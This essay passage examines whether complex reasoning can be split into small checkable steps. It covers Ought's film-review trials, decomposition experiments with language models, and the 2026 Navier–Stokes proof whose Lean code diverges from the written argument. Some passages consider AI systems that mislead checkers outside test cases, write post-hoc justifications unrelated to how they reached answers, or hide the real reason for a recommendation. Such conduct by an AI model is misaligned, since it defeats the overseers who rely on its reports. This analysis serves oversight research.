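One argument for the hypothesis is that people already break problems into smaller ones. Most people can't multiply 23 by 14 in one step, so they work out 23 × 10 and 23 × 4 and add the results. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take a job abroad will soon ask what the rent is, whether their partner could work there and how hard it would be to come back. Any thought that lasts more than a few seconds seems to turn into questions like these. If so, long thinking already consists of short thoughts, and factored cognition only distributes them.

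The claim that the tasks are independent is harder to accept than the claim that they are small. A person who works on a problem for a month chooses each question using everything they have learned so far, including from failed attempts they couldn't easily describe. A helper with one question and 15 minutes has none of this knowledge. People also get stuck, sometimes for weeks, because they can't think of a useful next question. Working out how to divide the problem may therefore be a large part of the work, and nobody has a general method for breaking that part into smaller tasks.

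Factories and markets give some reason to hope that judgements can be broken into smaller ones, since they divide very large jobs among people who know little about the whole. But somebody had to work out where to divide each job, and a plan that depends on dividing everything can fail if one part can't be divided.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested the idea on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert employed by Ought read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step.

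Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. Some judged a smaller claim from up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal. Others assumed the smaller claims were true and judged whether the main claim followed. At least four people judged every step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

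Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so the judges weren't relying on what they already knew. Judges given arguments of about four steps accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. When the quotations were attached directly to the main claim, in a single step, judges accepted 9 true claims and 2 false ones. That difference is too small to show that the extra level helped. Ought also chose the thresholds for these results after seeing the data. Under another setting, which Ought used to study the mistakes, judges accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

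The judges did find some weak steps. In nine of the arguments for false claims, at least a quarter of the judges gave some step a probability below about 25 per cent. This happened in only one argument for a true claim.

In eight of the nine wrong acceptances, judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims included that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. These seem to support the main claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and there was none to show that something was absent.

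Smaller steps would probably have helped in that case. One of them would have had to state that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular, and the expert would have found nothing in the review to support that claim.

Another false claim was that the activists in a film were high school students. The review called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults, and mentioned that one was a college graduate. But the details that settled the question were scattered through the review, and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short rebuttal.

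The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 wrong rejections. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small argument. Ought expected larger arguments to help with this but had not tested them. The employees who wrote the claims knew the experiment's purpose and chose claims that suited arguments of this size, so the results may not apply to other kinds of claim.

### Evidence spread over many weak signals

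A paragraph in a review on Ebert's site describes a decent woman called Ruth who has to deal with a racist at work, a man revving his truck in traffic and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. As Ought points out, no single sentence in the paragraph says much about the quality of the film, but the paragraph as a whole is positive. A judge who sees only two of its sentences has very little evidence to use.

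When evidence is spread out like this, a checker can sample it. Suppose a prover says that two thirds of 10,000 customer comments are complaints. The checker can read 200 at random and estimate the proportion to within about seven percentage points. A few misread comments won't matter much with a majority this clear.

This works well for complaints because each comment usually makes sense by itself, but it is harder with weak signals. Suppose a review contains 200 independent details, each 1.1 times as likely to appear in a favourable review as in an unfavourable one. Starting from even odds, the details together raise the odds that the review is favourable to about 190 million to 1 (1.1²⁰⁰). If the true figure for each detail is 1.05, the odds are about 17,000 to 1, and if it is 1, they stay even.

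Few people could tell a likelihood ratio of 1.1 from a ratio of 1 by looking at a detail, so asking judges about the details one at a time is unlikely to help. The checker would do better to count how often each detail appears in favourable and unfavourable reviews. If a detail appears in 55 per cent of favourable reviews and 50 per cent of unfavourable ones, it takes about 1,600 reviews of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The details must also be independent. If the 200 details amount to 20 separate ones, each repeated ten times, the odds are only about 7 to 1.

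### Recognition without stated grounds

A strong chess player may glance at a position and see that White is better without being able to explain why to a weaker player. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner, but had almost no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. The master's skill seems to depend on familiar patterns from real games, which a player can recognise without being able to list.

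Radiologists have a similar ability. Karla Evans and colleagues found in 2016 that radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could identify women with breast cancer more often than chance, even when the image showed only the other breast, where there was no tumour to point to. Asking them for smaller steps might produce reasons, but a checker couldn't assume those reasons explained the judgement.

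When a judgement can't be broken into smaller ones, the checker can test whether the person making it is reliable. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that we should trust an expert's intuition only if the subject has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess and reading many kinds of medical scan meet these conditions much better than long-range political forecasting does.

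A good record takes many cases to establish. If a radiologist judges 300 scans with known results and makes no errors, we can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate on similar scans is below 1 per cent, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scans without an error.

Accepting a judgement because of the judge's record is reasonable, but it means trusting the judge without checking the step. The record covers similar cases, and this one may be unusual. The record also offers little protection if the judge can tell which cases are tests and has a reason to mislead the checker on the others.

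### Steps in concepts the checker lacks

Ought gives the example of asking what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken, a question that 15 minutes won't be enough to answer. A physicist might answer it in steps that are all easy for another physicist. Someone who has never heard of supersymmetry could still check some of the arithmetic, but splitting the other steps further wouldn't help much as long as the pieces used the same unfamiliar terms.

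The prover can teach the checker what the terms mean, but the total time this takes depends on how many people have to learn them. Suppose an argument has 100 steps that take 15 minutes each to check, and the background takes 40 hours to learn. One person can learn it and check everything in 65 hours. If 100 people check one step each, they need 4,025 hours in total. When the concepts take a long time to learn, it is therefore better to have a few checkers who know the subject than many who know little.

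Replacing every term with its definition avoids the course but can make the argument much longer, for the same reason removing lemmas does. It also doesn't help with concepts people learn mainly from examples, such as what an abnormal scan looks like, where a written description is a poor substitute for seeing hundreds of them.

### Tests with language models

In 2023, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, measured what a model loses when it answers subquestions without the original context. This early test, now mainly of historical interest, gave an Anthropic model 1,200 multiple-choice questions, including whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In *factored decomposition*, the model split this into questions about what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch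 is, and answered each one in a separate context.

| Method | Correct answers | Fall in accuracy with misleading context |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only, no written reasoning | 79.7% | 10.5 points |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 11.3 points |
| Subquestions answered in one context | 85.6% | 16.0 points |
| Subquestions answered separately | 81.8% | 3.6 points |

Separating the subquestions lowered accuracy by about four points compared with ordinary reasoning, but it made the model much harder to mislead, because the model did most of its work without the hints in the original question.

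Dividing a task can also use many more tokens. On grade-school mathematics problems, *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) reports that planning subtasks and then carrying them out separately got 92.3 per cent right, using about 2,443 tokens per problem, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning got 93.2 per cent right with about 396. These problems are short enough for a model to handle in one go, so decomposition has little chance to help.

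In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and can't place a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to the model asked for one move and supplied only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

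If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer gets ahead by k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and no voting, we would expect about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the chance of even one error is about 0.1 per cent, assuming that errors are independent. In practice, a few moves were unusually hard for the model, and one took 18 rounds of voting, but the system made no mistakes.

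Voting lowers the chance of reaching the right answer when most votes are wrong. If each vote has a 40 per cent chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of the right answer to 23 per cent. Ought's judges tended to believe claims, even false ones, so adding more judges might not have exposed a bad step.

Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. They say their experiment tests execution, not insight, and ask whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or that would take too much computing to divide. In preliminary work, they had models find their own ways to divide the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) still lists the best size for a separate subtask as an open question.

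Fact-checking is closer to ordinary judgement, and the results are mixed. According to *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025), earlier studies had found that splitting claims didn't reliably improve verification across texts of different lengths and verifiers of different strengths. To find out why, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), and people selected the evidence relevant to each one.

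Splitting helped a model judge the rumours only when each smaller claim came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every smaller claim, splitting often made the results worse. A confident mistake about a smaller claim also damaged the final answer more than a verdict of "unverified" did, which is another reason to let a checker leave some steps undecided.

Writing the smaller claims seems to be the easier part, at least for factual text. *VetScore* (2026) checked 120 passages about veterinary medicine that software had split into separate claims, and found problems in 11. Most were minor, such as a slight change of meaning or a pronoun that no longer referred to anything.

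### As easy to learn as the hardest step

Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, prove that splitting a task can make it much easier to learn. In their setting, a model sees worked examples that include the intermediate results, learns each step separately and then combines the steps. If a task has k steps, the number of examples it needs is

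N(ε, δ) = the largest of Nᵢ(ε/cₖ, δ/k) for i = 1, …, k.

Here ε is the error we will accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Nᵢ is the number of examples needed to learn step i, and cₖ allows for errors that grow as they pass through later steps. If three steps need 50, 200 and 80 examples at the required accuracy, 200 examples are enough for the whole task, because each example can be used to learn all three steps.

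In one arithmetic experiment, GPT-4o had to work out a hidden sequence of operations from ten examples. It succeeded 56 per cent of the time with eight operations when the examples showed the result of each one. When there were only two operations but the examples hid the result between them, its success rate fell to 35 per cent.

The theorem treats the number of steps, k, as fixed. As k grows, cₖ can grow exponentially, so many easy steps may still be hard to learn together. When every result was shown, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 97 per cent for one operation to 56 per cent for eight.

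Asking for smaller steps also assumes that someone already knows how to divide the task. In another experiment, each example had ten bits, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of certain bits were 1. The model had to discover which bits mattered. With four relevant bits, GPT-4o got 54 per cent right, about the same as guessing. When the examples included an intermediate step that blanked out the irrelevant bits, it got 94 per cent right.

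Whoever wrote that step had to know which bits mattered, which was most of what the model was trying to find out. When all ten bits mattered, there was nothing to blank out, and GPT-4o got 50 per cent right with the extra step. The theorem can help a checker whose prover already has a useful division, but it doesn't help anyone find one.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

How someone finds an idea can matter much less than whether they can justify it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the *context of discovery* from the *context of justification* in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). If someone dreams that 8,051 is 83 × 97, a checker can multiply the two numbers and ignore the dream.

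Srinivasa Ramanujan's letters to G. H. Hardy in 1913 contained many formulas with almost no proofs. Mathematicians could look for their own proofs without reconstructing how Ramanujan had found the formulas. They proved many of them, but some of his claims about prime numbers turned out to be wrong.

Some acts of recognition can also be checked using separate evidence for their conclusions, without breaking the intuition into smaller steps. A chess player who senses a forced win can justify it by giving a reply to each of the opponent's moves. A radiologist who has a bad feeling about a scan can order a biopsy.

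Forecasts usually offer no such evidence when people need it. Suppose an analyst gives a party a 70 per cent chance of winning an election. A checker can look up the polls and past results but may still not see why the figure is 70 per cent and not 55. The election won't settle this, since either result is compatible with both figures. Telling the two apart reasonably reliably would take about 60 similar forecasts, and an analyst who predicts events decades away may never build up such a record.

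There may be no later event to test a judgement of taste against. A checker can find out whether other critics liked a film, but that measures agreement, and a critic who disagrees with the others may have noticed something they missed.

Strategic judgements are hard to check for a different reason. A company that enters a new market and fails doesn't find out how it would have done by staying out, and it may make only a few such decisions in a decade. When a board considers a proposal, it can ask for smaller steps and check the sales figures, costs and arithmetic. If the proposal also depends on a director's sense of how a rival will respond, the board can record that as an unchecked judgement and decide how much money to risk on it.

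## Whether the expanded version is the same argument

In mathematics, a prover's expansion of a step may not contain the reasoning that originally led to it, just as the reasons a radiologist gives for a quick impression may have played no part in forming it. The checker can then pass every line of the expansion without having examined the reasoning behind the original step.

A successful check can support any of these claims, and it often supports only the first:

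- The conclusion is true.
- The original step was sound, so the reason the prover had in mind really does establish the conclusion.
- The prover reached the conclusion by the reasoning in the expansion.

Suppose a student writes "n is odd, so n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and 8 divides their product, n² − 1". The checker asks for smaller steps, and the student copies out a four-line proof that sets n = 2k + 1 and gets n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1). Every line passes, so the conclusion is true. But the student may have thought that 8 divides the product of any two even numbers, which is false, since 2 × 6 = 12. Or she may have known that one of two consecutive even numbers is always a multiple of 4, which makes the original step sound. The expansion fits both possibilities, so the checker has to ask her why the conclusion follows from the two numbers being even.

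Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, got a similar result from a chatbot. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the faulty version gives −1 instead of 1. They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a proof that used the correct factors. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but someone who saw only the result might think the original was right.

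### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that an internal AI system had proved that a smooth flow can break down. The company released a written proof and a Lean formalisation.

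According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the written proof is 166 pages long. The formalisation took about another 17 hours, according to *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

The proof concerns a fluid with an external force acting on it. The wording of the prize problem allows this, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. The case without the force attracts more interest, and the proof doesn't settle it. So even when a check shows that a conclusion is true, people can disagree about whether it is the conclusion they wanted.

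Few mathematicians doubt the theorem. The Lean code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the community seemed to agree that the result was correct. Quanta Magazine also attributes mathematicians' confidence to the Lean check. But in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think anyone had completely verified the written proof "on the human side".

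### A bound that changed

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the written proof with the Lean code and found that they didn't match. One mismatch is in a lemma showing that two solutions must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between their velocities and π the difference between their pressures. The aim is to prove that w is zero everywhere.

The fluid fills all of space, so the proof works with a large ball of radius R. It uses a *cut-off function* φ, which equals 1 inside the ball and falls smoothly to 0 further out. The cut-off enters the calculation as φ⁸. This creates an extra term that combines π, w and the slope of φ⁸, and the proof needs a limit on the size of that term. The two versions give different limits:

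- Written proof: C[(B + 1)√B/R + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)]
- Lean proof: C[(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)]

Here B measures how large w is and A measures how rapidly w changes, both in the region the cut-off selects. C is a constant that doesn't depend on R and may differ between the two versions. The last part has the same form in both versions, but A appears only in the Lean version. The written proof contains an inequality that bounds B in terms of A, but getting from the Lean bound to the written one would require bounding A in terms of B.

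The bounds differ because the derivations do. The slope of φ⁸ contains seven factors of φ, and the two proofs share them out differently:

| | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Factors of φ grouped with the pressure | 4 | 2 |
| Factors of φ grouped with w | 3 | 5 |
| Main method | Bounds the pressure part directly, citing a published theorem | Moves the hardest operation onto the part with w, then bounds that part by its derivative |
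| What the bound depends on, apart from R | B | A and B |

The derivative in the Lean method is what brings in A.

If the Lean proof of the lemma is right, then w is zero and the written bound is true, since it reduces to 0 ≤ 0. But the written proof uses the bound to show that w is zero, so it can't justify the bound by assuming that w is zero. Lean has confirmed the lemma's conclusion but hasn't checked this argument for it.

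The written proof and the Lean proof also differ in how many derivatives one bound requires. The bound appears in a lemma that reverses a derivative taken in a fixed direction. The written proof bounds the first m derivatives of the result using m + 4 derivatives of the original function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. This may not affect the final theorem, since the functions have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who cites the paper for the stronger bound would be relying on a result that Lean didn't check.

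Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but doesn't guarantee the written proof, which they think needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim to have found an error in the written proof. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, they noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it.

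OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. That would fit the company's labelling of the code as formalisations of the "results" in the paper. One proof of the result would then have been checked by a machine, while the other would still need checking by people. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal and that the Lean code contains a solution.

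OpenAI also may not have fully understood the written proof when it released it. IT之家, relaying an article in Scientific American, reported on 17 October that several groups of experts no longer thought the proof followed a method developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Gonzalo Cao-Labora suggested that the resemblance might be superficial. If these experts are right, people had misjudged the main idea of a proof whose conclusion a computer had already confirmed.

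### Checking without understanding

Gómez-Serrano told NPR that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much". He said it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how its ideas fit together. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with a colleague at Anthropic, called it terribly written. Buckmaster was also in a dispute with OpenAI over the result, but the others made much the same complaint.

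You can check every step of an argument without learning why it works, because each check concerns only one step and the claims it uses. Another proof of the line about odd squares shows this. Every odd number leaves a remainder of 1, 3, 5 or 7 when divided by 8. The squares of these remainders are 1, 9, 25 and 49, and each is one more than a multiple of 8. So 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n.

Checking the four remainders gives a complete proof that is easy to check, but it makes the result look like a coincidence. The longer proof uses the factorization n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1), where the 4 comes from the algebra and the last factor of 2 comes from k and k + 1 being consecutive. It also shows why 16 won't always work, while someone who had checked only the remainders would have to start again.

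Mathematicians hoped that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would teach them something reusable. Buckmaster said that a deeper understanding of the equations could provide new tools for studying complicated flows, including turbulence. A theorem with only a certificate of correctness doesn't provide those tools, and asking for smaller steps won't produce them if the reader already accepts every step. It would be better to ask for a shorter version that separates the main idea from the routine work.

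### The correspondence problem

Hamami defends the standard view that an ordinary proof is rigorous if someone could routinely translate it into a formal one. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue that both supporters and critics of this view have neglected the basic question of what makes a formal proof a version of one particular ordinary proof.

Suppose a theorem has two proofs. One is clumsy, but mathematicians are fairly sure it works. The other is elegant and connects several fields, but nobody knows whether it is right. If any formal proof of the theorem counts as a formalisation of the elegant one, then producing one shows only that the theorem is provable, which mathematicians already believed. To learn whether the elegant idea works, they need a formal proof that corresponds to it.

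DeDeo and Duede divide this correspondence into two conditions. The formal statement must adequately *represent* the original claim, and the formal proof must *track* the original steps, preserving how they depend on each other. A formal proof may split or reorder steps and still track them. According to Hansen, the Navier–Stokes code adequately represents the final theorem, but its proof of the pressure bound does not track the original steps.

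They illustrate tracking with a common mistake in Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. The faulty version assumes that N is the largest prime and forms a new number by multiplying all the numbers up to N together and adding 1. No number from 2 to N divides this new number, and the faulty version wrongly concludes that it must be prime. With N = 5, for example, the new number is 121, which is 11 × 11. The correct proof needs only a prime factor of the new number. Lean can prove Euclid's theorem, but a valid Lean proof won't contain the mistaken step, so it can't confirm the faulty version.

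A formal version can also misrepresent the original argument. In an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, the definition of "prime" accidentally excluded every number. The proof went through because any statement is true of all the members of an empty set. Bastounis and colleagues give another example, in which a text defines n as the smallest number with some property, although no number has it. Lean's library returns 0 for the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers, so a translation that uses this convention compiles even though no such n exists.

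They also prove that no program can decide in every such case whether the number exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This result rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary papers, where a checker can ask the author to prove that the number exists.

Practical failures are more worrying. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56 per cent of that book's target statements as formalised, but McCarthy couldn't find an accurate one. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems.

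### More statements to compare

Stating more of the intermediate claims can make the comparison easier. DeDeo and Duede's example is the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets with unusually small sumsets. The written proof has about 13,000 words and 17 statements labelled as theorems, corollaries, lemmas or propositions. The Lean version has at least 910 *declarations*, which are named definitions and results, each with an explicit statement.

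They describe the Lean version as having at least ten times as many declarations as the written proof. This is a fair approximation, but the ratio depends on what counts as a declaration in the written proof. If we count only the 17 labelled statements, the ratio is more than 50. If we add 67 numbered formulas and 15 to 20 definitions, as they suggest, it is about nine. By a similarly broad count, the human-written part of the eight-dimensional sphere-packing project had about 14 times as many declarations as the original paper.

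DeDeo and Duede think the extra declarations help, because a reader can usually understand a formal statement more easily than the code that proves it. If the intermediate statements match the original ones, there are fewer ways for the proof to differ from the original argument. But the reader has to compare them all, which would take about 30 hours for 910 declarations at two minutes each. Even if all the statements matched, that wouldn't show that each proof used the right premises.

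They describe two other sources of evidence. The *causal* evidence is whether someone wrote the formal steps by following the original ones. The *explanatory* evidence is whether the formal version fills a gap in the original or helps you understand it, in which case the two probably correspond. A person who formalises a proof by hand usually provides some of both, but an AI system that searches for any code that compiles may provide neither.

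Even a careful person can end up with a different proof if the library defines a concept differently or lacks a theorem, because the easiest proof to formalize may not follow the original argument. This might explain why the Lean version of the pressure bound doesn't use the theorem that the written proof cites, although Bastounis and colleagues don't say so.

### Keeping the original structure

Cabral, Do and colleagues (2026), in *ProofFlow*, try to make an AI translator follow the original proof. Their system works in stages:

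1. A language model reads the proof and draws a graph of which earlier claims each step uses.
2. Another model translates each step into a separate Lean lemma, with only those claims as premises.
3. A theorem-proving model tries to prove each lemma.

Restricting the premises prevents many shortcuts. One of their examples is almost the same as the line about odd squares. Without the restriction, the system proved a later step directly from n = 2k + 1. The result was valid, but it did not use the line from which the original proof had derived that step.

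They also propose a measure called *ProofScore*:

ProofScore = (f₁c₁d₁ + f₂c₂d₂ + … + fₙcₙdₙ) / n

For each of the n steps, f measures from 0 to 1 how faithfully the Lean statement expresses the original. The value of c is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't, and d is 1 if the step uses the right premises and 0 otherwise. Suppose four steps have faithfulness scores of 1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, but the third doesn't compile and the fourth uses the wrong premises. The total is (1 + 0.8 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.45.

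Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate-level problems. These are the results when the models reasoned at length before answering:

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs that compiled in full |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without restricted premises | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Translating the whole proof at once | 0.279 | 57.1% |
| Translating one step at a time into ordinary Lean code | 0.029 | 11.9% |

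The last method scored slightly higher, 0.046, without the extra reasoning. Translating the whole proof at once produced the most code that compiled, but it was often unfaithful to the original. Someone who checked only whether the proofs compiled would have chosen the wrong method for checking the original arguments.

The scores probably favour ProofFlow somewhat. Its design fixes the premises of each lemma, so every step gets d = 1, even if the first model misread the proof when it drew the graph. For the other methods, a language model judged whether the premises were right. It also judged whether every method's statements were faithful. Newer models might produce more proofs that compile, but they could still misread the original.

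ProofFlow also tries to disprove any step it can't prove. For the faulty polynomial proof, it should turn the wrong factorisation into its own lemma, fail to prove it, and then refute it with a case such as x = 0. In the main test, it traced 2.2 per cent of steps to problems in the original wording, which a translator that quietly repairs mistakes would have hidden.

### Expansions written afterwards

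Sometimes the formal proof is written before the paper. For *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) gave their AI system, AxiomProver, a theorem in ordinary language, and it produced a Lean proof without human help. People then wrote the paper, in which they acknowledge that the system's proofs "do not resemble the narrative presented in this paper". The Lean file has about 3,500 lines, and more than 1,000 of them prove a consequence of a classical theorem that the paper cites without proving.

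This is fine, since the Lean proof supports the theorem and mathematicians can judge the paper's argument for themselves. But a reader who followed every step of the paper would learn little about how the AI system found the result.

The same gap matters for process supervision. Lightman and colleagues scored the steps a model wrote while working toward an answer. If a checker instead asks for an expansion after the model has answered, the claim it has to justify is already fixed. The checker then scores a justification that may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

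Suppose one model works out the algebra for odd squares, while another tries 3, 5 and 7 and guesses that the pattern continues. Both then write the same four-line proof and get the same high score on each line. Training that uses only those scores rewards both models equally, so the second may become more likely to guess first and write a proof afterwards.

Training would still discourage some bad guesses. If the second model tested only n = 7 and n = 9 and guessed that 16 always divides n² − 1, a competent checker would reject its expansion. But training would not penalise guesses that turned out to be right, and a habit of guessing that works on training questions may fail on unfamiliar ones. Bastounis and colleagues describe a similar incentive in formalisation. If the written proof is wrong and an AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it, the system can succeed only by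 finding a different proof.

A model trained to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow can still guess the answer first and write a readable solution afterward. Making the answer depend on the written steps helps more. For example, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a model answer subquestions in separate contexts and then build its final answer from those results. A checker can also change one step and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may not have used that step, though it could have had another good reason for the same answer.

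### When any sound argument is enough

As with Ramanujan's formulas, it often doesn't matter how the prover found the answer, as long as someone can supply a sound argument for it. Cabral and colleagues accept that shortcuts are harmless if the only aim is to find some correct formal proof. Checking a new argument may also take much less work than reconstructing the original, especially if the prover no longer remembers it.

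This is a good reply if the checker only wants to know whether the conclusion is true. It works less well if others want to reuse an intermediate result, such as the bound with m + 4 derivatives, because the new proof may not include it. The new proof also gives the checker less reason to trust the prover's next unexpanded step, just as a student who always repairs her answers when asked may still be making the same mistake each time.

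A sound argument can also leave out the reason for a choice. Suppose an AI system recommends one of three suppliers and proves that this supplier meets every requirement. The other two might meet them as well. The checker can be sure that the recommended supplier is acceptable, but if the system preferred it for an undisclosed reason, adding detail to the proof would not reveal that reason.
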